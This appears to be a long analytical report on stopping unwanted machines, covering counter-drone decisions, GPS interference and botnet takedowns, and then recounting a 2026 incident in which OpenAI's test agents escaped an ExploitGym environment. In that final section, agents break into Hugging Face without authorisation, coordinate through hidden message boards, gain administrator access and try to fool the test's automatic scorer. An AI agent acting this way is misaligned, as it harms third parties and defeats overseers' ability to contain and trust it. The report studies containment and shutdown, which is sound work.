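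After watching demonstrations in March, the FAA (2026) announced in April that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft if the operators used proper safety controls. The announcement addressed the danger of a laser hitting an airliner, but not what went wrong in February, when one crew apparently aimed at a balloon and another shot down a colleague's drone.

By September the military was reporting that the laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75% (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, 2026). Losing 11 drones can't have directly caused such a drop. The government detected more than 27,000 drones near the southern border in the second half of 2024, or almost 150 a day, though it may have counted some drones many times. If the laser caused the drop, smugglers must have stopped flying or moved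 elsewhere, and two weeks is too short to tell whether they will come back.

### Airports that closed instead

European airports mostly avoided this kind of accident in the autumn of 2025 by suspending flights rather than trying to stop the drones. Copenhagen Airport closed for almost four hours on 22 September. The police chose not to shoot and later could not establish whether there had been any drones.

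Munich Airport closed on two successive evenings at the start of October. The airport reported that the first closure stopped 17 departures, diverted 15 arrivals and affected nearly 3,000 passengers. The second affected about 6,500. On the second evening, two police patrols saw drones near the runways at the same time. This is better evidence than a single sighting, but the drones left before anyone could identify them.

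In Vilnius the authorities did identify the objects, which were balloons that smugglers in Belarus were using to send cigarettes into Lithuania. About 25 balloons crossed the border on the night of 4 to 5 October 2025, and the airport's closure affected some 6,000 passengers, according to Lithuania's crisis management centre. A balloon drifts with the wind and doesn't depend on a command link or satellite navigation, so jamming would not have stopped the balloons even if the airport had owned jammers.

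Closing an airport protects passengers from a collision, whatever the object is and whoever sent it. But each closure slightly harms a few thousand people, even when the sighting was a mistake, and it gives anyone who wants to disrupt air traffic an easy way to do it. It is also hard to know when to reopen. Police who have brought a drone down can show the airport the wreckage, but when a drone disappears, the airport has to decide how long to wait after the last sighting.

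### Interference with satellite navigation

Far more flights encounter false or missing satellite signals than missiles or drones. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that losses of GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference in 2023 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025.

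These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. The increase in Sweden may partly reflect crews becoming more willing to report a problem they had heard about. OPSGROUP's 1,500 flights are around 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 commercial flights worldwide each day. The proportion is much higher near the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

Interference rarely endangers a flight by itself, since airliners have inertial sensors and can use radio beacons on the ground. But it adds to the crew's work and removes a layer of safety. Spoofing can also trigger false warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and a crew that has learned to ignore them may ignore a real one.

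Some of this interference certainly comes from drone defence, but how much is unknown. Ukraine uses spoofing to send Shaheds off course, and Russia uses electronic warfare to protect cities and refineries from Ukrainian drones. Neither country can confine the signals to the battlefield. Drone defence probably also caused the loss of navigation on flight 8243, since it happened while Russian forces were dealing with drones.

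For most of the rest, the motive has to be inferred. European governments have traced much of the Baltic interference to Russian territory, including the Kaliningrad region. A transmitter there could be used to protect a naval base from drones, to protect it from missiles, or to harass Russia's neighbours, and an airliner's receiver would record the same thing in each case. Timing could help distinguish these motives, since interference that starts and ends with a drone raid is probably defensive. If it continues for months when no drones are flying, it needs another explanation.

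Police and airport equipment in Western Europe and the United States probably adds very little. Few organisations there are allowed to jam anything, and those that are tend to avoid jamming satellite signals, as the organisers of the Oslo trial did.

### Who may stop a drone

In the United States, only a few federal agencies were allowed to bring down drones until Congress extended that power in December 2025. The Associated Press reported that some state and local police forces are now allowed to do so if their officers have the proper training. The armed forces act under a separate law, which covers certain military sites and was at issue in the El Paso dispute.

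The 2026 World Cup was one of the first big events after that change. The federal government gave states more than $250 million to prepare for drones before the matches and the celebrations of the country's 250th birthday, and it planned to award as much again later in the year. The spending shows how worried officials were, but not how often police stopped a drone at a stadium or how many of the pilots had simply flown into a restricted area by mistake.

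In Poland, the operational commander of the armed forces can order pilots to fire at drones that violate the border. The prosecutors in the Wyryki case cited the law on protecting the state border and the constitution's provisions about defending the country and its citizens as the basis for this power. They also concluded that soldiers who act within their duties commit no crime even if they destroy a house. For more ordinary threats, Polish aviation law lets the police, border guards and several other services destroy a drone or take control of it. Unusually, it also gives this power to some licensed armed guards at protected sites.

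British law gives the police the main role. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets officers order a pilot to land and search people for drones in some circumstances. Senior officers can also authorise interference with a drone or its radio link to prevent or detect certain offences, such as flying contraband into a prison.

A stadium owner or a power company normally has none of these powers. US federal law prohibits private jammers and their sale to the public. US law also treats a drone as an aircraft, so a landowner who shoots one down may be breaking the law that protects airliners from sabotage. In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference with radio a crime.

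These bans exist mainly because a person with a jammer can't see whom else it affects. In 2013 the US communications regulator proposed a fine of almost $32,000 for a driver who kept a small jammer in a company truck to stop the employer from tracking it. The jammer had interfered with a satellite-based landing system at Newark Airport, and the driver almost certainly didn't know. If every stadium, prison and film set were allowed to use jammers, airports would have to deal with many sources of interference at once.

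The bans also mean that a private site may detect a drone within seconds but then have to wait for the police, who often arrive after the drone has gone. Training more police forces to stop drones would shorten that wait without letting everyone transmit.

### When is it worth acting?

A simple calculation helps compare these cases. Let *p* be the chance that the drone would do harm, *H* the size of that harm, *e* the chance that the chosen method prevents it, and *C* the expected harm of acting, in the same units as *H*.

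If the defender does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If the defender acts, the drone still does its harm whenever the method fails, which contributes *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H*, and acting adds *C*. Acting is better when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that *p* = 0.01, *e* = 0.5 and *H* = 100. These values and those below are notional. The expected gain from acting is 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5. Acting would do more harm than good over a crowd, where falling debris makes *C* = 2, but would be worthwhile against an equally dangerous drone over empty ground, where *C* = 0.1.

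The formula also gives the lowest *p* that justifies acting, *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*), which is 4% over the crowd and 0.2% over the empty ground. A commander only has to judge whether *p* is above or below that threshold, but a reasonable estimate made in a hurry could easily range from 0.1% to 10%. At 0.1% the gain is 0.05 and the defender should hold fire even over the empty ground, while at 10% the gain is 5 and the defender should act even over the crowd.

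Estimating *p* is difficult because sensors show where a drone is and perhaps what type it is, but seldom what it carries or why it is there. Most of the drones over Poland were unarmed, and the drone shot down near Fort Hancock was friendly. Defenders have to start with a general estimate of how common dangerous drones are and adjust it as evidence comes in, so their conclusion depends heavily on the initial estimate.

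For example, suppose a drone turns towards a power station. Imagine that 90% of armed drones would do this, and 5% of harmless ones. If one drone in 1,000 is armed to begin with, the chance that this one is armed rises to:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

If one drone in 100 is armed to begin with, the same turn raises the chance to about 15%. With *e* and *H* as before, 15% is easily high enough to justify acting over a crowd, while the earlier figure is too low. Two competent officers could watch the same radar screen and reach opposite decisions because one has served near a war zone and the other at a provincial airport.

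*C* is hard to estimate for a different reason. Much of it may come from rare disasters, so experience will usually make it look small. Suppose a missile has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing down an airliner and killing all 67 people on board. That alone adds 0.067 expected deaths to *C*. If the drone has a 1% chance of killing two people and the missile would prevent this 80% of the time, firing prevents only 0.016 expected deaths. A crew could fire hundreds of missiles under these conditions without an accident and become confident that firing was the right choice.

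The harm also depends on things the defender can't see, such as how a particular drone behaves when it loses its signal, where a missile comes down if it misses, and who else is using the frequency. Other defenders may not learn these things even afterwards. For example, any explanation the prosecutors have for the missile at Wyryki is secret.

Before any drone appears, planners can map where people live, where fuel is stored and where airliners fly, and decide which methods are acceptable in each area. The officer on duty then mainly has to judge *p* and *e*. Closing the airspace before firing can reduce *C*, though it means cancelling some flights. On that view, the FAA's order at El Paso was reasonable, even if it arose from an unreasonable dispute.

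The formula compares only acting now with never acting, but defenders can often wait for the drone to leave a built-up area. With the original numbers, acting over the crowd has a net value of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drone will reach open ground without doing harm and still be within range. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2, which is better than firing now or never firing. If the defender is certain that the drone will attack, acting now is worth 50 − 2 = 48 and waiting is worth 0.5 × (50 − 0.1) ≈ 25, so it is right to fire over the crowd. The NATO pilots over Kaunas were apparently in the first situation. They waited and then missed in open country, but a miss caused by bad luck or poor aim doesn't make the decision to wait a mistake.

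## Botnet takedowns: stopping software on other people's computers

Unlike a wrecked drone, a botnet can grow back from any copy that survives, and its controller usually wants it to. Police and technology companies have been trying to stop botnets for more than 20 years, on computers whose owners mostly don't know about the infection. Nobody else has had as much practice at stopping many copies of a machine at once. The results are fairly well documented because courts publish many of their orders and security companies count infections as part of their business.

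### How investigators stop a botnet

In most botnets, the infected computers take their orders from a few servers. Police can seize those servers, or a court can order the transfer of the domain names that infected computers use to find them. Defenders then often redirect the computers to a server they control, which is called sinkholing. This lets them count the victims and warn them, but not every owner acts on a warning. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that millions of computers still carried Conficker, one of the largest botnets, years after defenders had sinkholed it.

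Internet and hosting providers can block traffic to a control server or shut the server down, sometimes very quickly. Arrests remove the people who would rebuild the botnet, but many of them live in countries that will not extradite them.

Removing the software from victims' machines is the most intrusive kind of takedown. Police normally need a court's permission to do it, because they are altering computers that belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

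### TrickBot and Emotet

TrickBot was a network of more than a million infected computers when Microsoft announced legal action against it, Bajak (2020) reported in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*. Microsoft and its partners feared that criminals would use TrickBot to spread ransomware, which locks up a victim's computers, before the US presidential election in November 2020. CyberScoop reported in *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* that a Pentagon hacking unit also attacked TrickBot.

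Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) describes the first days of the takedown, when the company identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, so Microsoft went back to court and disabled 58 of those, in one case less than six minutes after notifying the provider. Counting these replacements raised the share of servers disabled from 90% to 94%, or 120 of 128.

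The seven original servers still running were infected household devices. Internet providers had to clean routers like these without cutting off their owners.

TrickBot survived the operation. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months, and TrickBot was the most common malware (harmful software) in three months of 2021. The count includes only the victims that one company saw, so it can't show how much TrickBot shrank. Microsoft's stated aim was only to disrupt TrickBot around the election, and the operation probably did that. In October 2020, Microsoft reported that the operators seemed busier setting up servers than starting new attacks.

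The security company Intel 471 judged at the time that TrickBot's operators could easily rebuild even if somebody cleaned every infected computer. The Emotet takedown soon came close to testing that judgment.

Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers and replaced the malware there with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the police file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the operators. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

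In April 2021 the police went further and had Emotet uninstall itself from all the infected computers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that it was running again almost ten months after the original takedown, because computers infected with TrickBot had started installing it. An earlier operation had only weakened the TrickBot botnet, which left one way for Emotet to return after the police had removed the working copies.

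The new Emotet was smaller, though estimates of its size differ. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the large network operator Lumen, reports about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries in just under four months, or around 1,200 a day, compared with about 5,500 a day before the takedown. Ladutska and colleagues measured activity instead of infected computers, and put it at half the old level or more in late 2021. A small botnet can still send a lot of spam. On either estimate, the takedown led to ten months of almost no activity and then a weaker botnet, which is the best result among these cases.

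### Lumma and StealC

Lumma is a program that steals passwords and bank details, and its developer rents it to other criminals. It infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in the two months to 16 May 2025, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. Microsoft and several governments then seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, and the US Department of Justice took over the central command system.

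Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of accounts Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and was back to its usual level by July. Trend Micro counted attacks on its own customers, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 394,000. But if the takedown had done lasting damage, it should have been visible in both companies' figures.

The developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had twice wiped the main server's disks, including the backups, but could not seize the server because it was outside their jurisdiction. Lumma began to use Russian hosting companies more, which made the next takedown harder. Later in 2025 somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members, who may have been harder to replace than its domains, and Trend Micro described a significant upheaval in the market for such programs.

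Police had to take down StealC, another password stealer, twice within five months. In June 2026 they seized around 50 domains and nearly 200 servers linked to StealC and a second program (Poireault, 2026, *Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*). In November they dismantled more than 100 StealC servers in a rebuilt network. Investigators had traced the new network to a "bulletproof" hosting company, which ignores complaints about its customers. The FBI had seized that company in October. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that nobody was arrested.

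### The largest takedown of 2026

The largest takedown of 2026 by number of infected devices seems to be the one on 19 March. The United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected more than 3 million devices (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). Most of the devices were household items such as webcams, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working.

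The size of these botnets is uncertain. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives an estimate of one to four million devices for Aisuru and KimWolf alone. A flood linked to Aisuru in November 2025 was nearly six times as large as the biggest attack of 2024. Most DDoS attacks in 2025 lasted less than ten minutes, which leaves people little time to respond.

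CyberScoop reported that the operation disrupted the control servers of all four botnets and that police also acted against operators in Canada and Germany. But the owner of an infected webcam may never learn about the operation, and another criminal can infect the device again.

The figure of three million therefore dates from before the takedown, and there is no equally good figure from afterwards. Aisuru's history is a reason for caution, because its operators used it to start KimWolf in October 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026), much as TrickBot restarted Emotet. On 2 January 2026, more than two months before anyone disrupted the servers, a security company published the weakness that let KimWolf spread so fast, which slowed it somewhat.

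Sality was much smaller by the time of its takedown but technically harder to stop. It had been running since 2003 as a peer-to-peer botnet (US Department of Justice, *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*). Infected computers passed commands directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and the authorities used the botnet's own peer-to-peer connections to cut the computers off from the operators. CrowdStrike called it the most complex botnet takeover it had ever conducted (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

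The takedown of the Sality botnet cut off just over 15,000 computers, about 1.5% of the 1 million it controlled at its peak. The Brussels Times used the peak figure in its headline, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Sality had lost most of its computers before the takedown, perhaps because people replaced them.

### A takedown that researchers could measure

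Most of these before-and-after numbers come from organisations that took part in the takedown or sell protection against botnets. The best independent measurements are of a related business, "booters", which are websites that carry out DDoS attacks for paying customers, from a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters it could reach, about half of all those operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues studied the effects in a USENIX Security paper. They had helped the police choose the targets, and they hosted the page shown to visitors of seized sites, so they could count those visits directly. Their conclusions are unflattering to the police, although the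 partnership might have given them a reason to be generous.

The team used four sets of attack records covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from networks of decoy computers, one from customers of the network company Netscout, and one from the booters themselves. Every Monday for two years, the researchers copied the attack totals that booters advertise on their websites, from 207 booters in all.

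The researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly attack counts, because attacks rise and fall with the seasons and a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The model estimates how many attacks there would have been without the takedown, given the long-term trend and the time of year, and how far the actual counts after the takedown differed from that. The table shows the fall after the December seizures. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the model's published coefficients.

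| Attack records | Weekly attacks before and after | Estimated fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (4–26%) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. All four estimates are statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are wide, and the Hopscotch result is compatible with almost no effect. Four different ways of counting all showed a fall, which is more convincing than any single estimate. Netscout's records also show no significant change in other types of attack, as one would expect if the seizures had affected booters in particular.

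The fall lasted six weeks at most. By February 2023 the Hopscotch count had passed its earlier level. The May seizures had no clear effect in any of the four datasets.

Even the six-week effect may be partly seasonal. The December seizures took place just before Christmas, and two of the four datasets also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

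Attacks recovered more fully than the seized websites did. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new names, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. All 11 booters seized in May came back, typically in less than two days. Customers who still wanted attacks bought them elsewhere. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures, and small newcomers made up most of the shortfall in attacks.

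*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier seizure of 15 booter sites, in December 2018, had also reduced attack traffic only temporarily. In *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the newer study, the team argues that short disruptions are still worthwhile at times such as school holidays, when attacks peak. That seems right, provided the police allow for the resources needed to repeat the disruptions every year.

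### Harm to people who were not the target

In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order against No-IP, a company that let people give a fixed internet name to a home computer or security camera whose address kept changing. Criminals were using some of those names to control malware. Microsoft took over more than 20 of No-IP's domains, intending to block the criminals' traffic and let everyone else's through. The filtering failed, and No-IP said about 1.8 million customers and 4 million names lost service. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had fixed the problem within a day. It returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

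The judge had granted the order without hearing from No-IP, because a warning could also have reached the criminals. Secrecy is often necessary in a takedown, but here it prevented the people who knew how the service worked from pointing out what would break.

When the police were preparing to uninstall Emotet from victims' computers, the founder of a security company told CPO Magazine that removal might damage computers with unusual configurations.

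The worst results came from an unauthorised attempt. In August 2003 a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw and was programmed to delete itself in 2004. Its searches for new computers produced so much traffic that they overloaded networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it caused a shutdown of several hours in the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

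Welchia had to spread quickly to catch up with Blaster, and that spreading caused the harm. This is a discouraging precedent for proposals to release AI that hunts other AI. The police file in the Emotet case avoided the problem because it went only to computers that were already requesting an update from Emotet's servers.

### How much time an incomplete removal buys

Suppose there are *N* copies of a program and defenders remove a share *f* of them. That leaves (1 − *f*) × *N*. If the remaining copies double every *T* days, then after *t* days there are:

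(1 − *f*) × *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

The old number returns when this equals *N*, which happens after:

*t* = *T* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

If a takedown removes 99% of the copies (*f* = 0.99) and the survivors double daily, the botnet regains its original size in *t* = log₂(100), or about 6.6 days. Recovery takes 3.3 days if 90% are removed and 10 days if 99.9% are removed. Each further tenfold reduction in the survivors adds 3.3 days, although finding them probably gets harder each time. Slowing the growth is often more useful. If the copies double every two days instead of every day, recovery from a 99% removal takes 13.3 days. Publishing the weakness that KimWolf used slowed growth by making new infections harder, although it removed no copies.

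Repeated removal can keep the number of copies down only if each round removes more copies than have appeared since the last one. If the copies double daily and defenders remove them once a week, the number multiplies by 2⁷ = 128 between rounds, so each round has to remove more than 127 out of every 128 copies, or 99.2%. If the copies double once a month, removing about 15% a week is enough.

Removing every copy is harder still. If each copy independently has a 99% chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all is about 60% for 50 copies and 0.004% for 1,000.

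These formulas assume that the surviving copies keep doubling at a constant rate, that there are always more computers to infect and that defenders do nothing between rounds. Real growth slows when a program runs out of vulnerable computers. The survivors may also differ from the copies that defenders removed, since they could be the best hidden or on machines that nobody checks.

The formula doesn't fit the booter market, which returned to the level its customers wanted and then grew much more slowly. Under the formula, a 40% fall that reverses in six weeks implies a doubling time of about eight weeks, and at that rate attacks would grow roughly 80-fold in a year.

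The formula can also be too optimistic. By the formula, a botnet never regains its old size if defenders remove every copy (*f* = 1), but Emotet came back because its operators could start again through TrickBot. TrickBot's servers did not copy themselves either. Operators set them up one at a time, so the number of servers depended on how fast the operators worked and how fast Microsoft got court orders.

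### Where AI agents differ

Botnet software is small enough to run on a webcam without the owner noticing, which is why the March 2026 botnets could spread to millions of devices. A capable AI model can run in far fewer places. Its weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them takes time and creates traffic that somebody could notice. The owner of a data centre is also much more likely than the owner of a video recorder to notice an unexpected user.

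This makes rapid doubling hard to sustain. Suppose each copy of a model needs eight chips and defenders have reduced 10,000 copies to 100. To get back to 10,000 in 6.6 days, the copies would have to expand from 800 chips to 80,000. Somebody would have to pay for the additional chips, or their owners would have to not notice the loss. A handful of copies could double several times before reaching such a limit, however, so the limit helps defenders less when the original number is small.

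Less capable models run on ordinary computers, and agents using them would behave more like a botnet. Agents that send their requests to a developer's model share the weakness of a botnet with a central server, but they would be harder to stop if they could switch between several companies' models.

Locating a data centre helps less if the host refuses to cooperate. If the local government protects it, investigators in other countries can know exactly where it is and still have no lawful way to switch it off.

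Deterrence may also work less well against AI agents than against booter services. After the December 2022 seizures, one booter operator called the income "risky and unsustainable", and others put their source code up for sale or looked for freelance work. Arrests and warnings could similarly deter a person who runs an AI agent, but not an agent that nobody directs.

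## Two cases from 2026: runaway AI agents and bombed data centres

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI did not discover the break-in until a week after it ended. Hugging Face therefore had to remove the agents without help from OpenAI, their operator. OpenAI then had to stop them on its own computers, which took longer, even though it owned the agents and could legally switch them off at any time.

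Four months earlier, drones had damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes are rare evidence of what happens when somebody disables a large amount of cloud computing by force, although the attackers were not trying to stop an AI.

### The agents and their test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents left the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service, and entered Hugging Face using leaked credentials and weaknesses in its systems.

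OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

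These notes made the agents harder to stop. Each agent ran for a limited time on one task, but later agents could read the messages it left, so ending a single run achieved very little. Some agents even risked ruining their own results to run experiments that the others could learn from.

In other ways, these agents were fairly easy to stop. Hugging Face thought they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, they were trying to pass a test, which gives an agent less reason to resist a shutdown than a goal that requires it to keep running. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a Hugging Face engineer also noticed the agents asked only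 for a simulation whenever they sent a destructive command to a cloud service.

### Warnings before the break-in

The first signs came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. By then the agents had held administrator access to the service for several hours.

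The staff had detected the agents and identified them correctly, but they misjudged what the activity meant. Their mistake is easier to understand because the test asks agents to look for security flaws, so an agent scanning a network might seem to be doing its task in slightly the wrong place.

The agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July with the known flaw blocked, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

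Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI had deleted the old messages, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board was in use. Its later review found that agents had sometimes learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that the training had rewarded them for it. Deleting the messages could not remove this behaviour, which was already in the model's weights.

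The incident response managers had not yet understood how important the messages between agents were. They treated the problem as a compromised service. Their response was reasonable for that kind of problem, and it interrupted the agents for two days.

### How Hugging Face removed the agents

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday 11 July. In less than 13 hours they had gained administrator access to several clusters (groups of computers managed together). Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI models to sort security alerts, eventually connected the signals and flagged the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests it lost time over the weekend.

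According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then closed the weaknesses that the agents had used to enter, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the last agent action that the company could recover to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the security team had cut off network access by then.

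To clean up, Hugging Face replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, which summarises a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The rebuild took longer than expected because the agents had scattered harmless code from the test around the network, and it looked like malicious software. Whenever staff could not tell whether code was harmless, they rebuilt the machine. Ukrainian crews who shoot at decoys have a similar problem, since it may be safer to treat a harmless object as dangerous than to spend time checking it.

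Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy spares defenders from having to find everything the intruder left on it. Hugging Face could do this because it controlled the machines, but police who take down a botnet don't control the infected computers.

It is hard to say how much of the attack Hugging Face's response prevented. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, more than a day before the last recorded action, and could not establish why. Message traffic peaked on 11 July and dropped sharply late on 13 July. The response removed the agents' access, but the attack may already have been shrinking.

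When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had carried it out. It could not say whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or on a model that anyone can download. It had reported the incident to the police but could not name a suspect.

### Removing agents is not the same as stopping them

Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own computers. The model weights and the computing power running the agents were at OpenAI, so Hugging Face could not prevent the same agents, or new ones, from trying again or going somewhere else. A prison that jams a drone until it flies home has the same problem, because the pilot still has the drone.

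OpenAI (2026) announced in its updated statement that the agents had already used four accounts on four other online services. One account relayed their traffic and another stored data. Rebuilding Hugging Face's machines did not affect any of these accounts.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know that it needed to. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that the agents were OpenAI's.

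OpenAI's staff found out by accident three days later. While investigating a different alert, they came across Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI service in its own records.

This was lucky, because Hugging Face had published what happened, OpenAI was willing to share evidence against itself, and both had kept good records. An operator who did not want to be found would not have contacted the victim. If the victim had been a small company that quietly changed its passwords, it might never have learned who was responsible, and OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the credentials with a break-in.

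The law did little to speed things up. Schneier asks why the US has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from its author's experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. The threat of prosecution could encourage companies to watch their agents more closely, but it could also discourage them from telling victims when they find evidence against themselves. In this case, the victim learned the truth only because OpenAI got in touch.

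### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, from another ExploitGym run with a different unreleased model. Earlier agents had left behind a signing key, which can be used to create valid administrator passes. The new agents found it and made themselves administrators again. Emotet had also returned through a route that survived the first clean-up. Here, the old agents did not have to survive or plan a return, because new agents found the key.

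Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had gained full control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. The table shows how the shutdown continued.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began to stop the active test runs | Accounts and message areas that the agents had created |
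| 20 July | Ended six sets of processes, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked the test | Other work using the same family of models |
| By 23 July | Staff reported all workloads with that family shut down, and locked the weights | Some training or inference, which ended two days later |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference with the main research model and models derived from it | A little-used saved version from the same family |
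| 29 July | Shut down that saved version | Stored weights, under restricted access |

On 25 July OpenAI stopped inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions). Staff had reported the workloads shut down two days earlier, so that report was either premature or covered only some kinds of work. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and the next day it shut down another saved version from the same family.

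Companies save many versions of a model during training, and each one can run. OpenAI therefore had the problem of many copies within a single company, and was still finding them ten days after it began stopping the runs. The on-call staff could have prevented the entire later break-in by stopping the run on 27 June, though the agents in the next run might have found the same flaws.

OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, rather than deleting the weights altogether. This is containment, since anybody with the right access could start the model again. OpenAI had good reason to keep the weights, because deleting them would also have prevented experiments to find out why the model behaved as it did.

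Stopping also delayed OpenAI's own work. It paused training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other research projects were also waiting. A company that expects a shutdown to delay its research by weeks has a reason to hesitate, and it may hesitate most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was on 27 June.

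### What would have stopped them sooner

OpenAI is now building tools to halt every test of a given kind, or every agent of a given type, across the company. It has also expanded its monitoring of the text in which models reason before they act. When that monitoring raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

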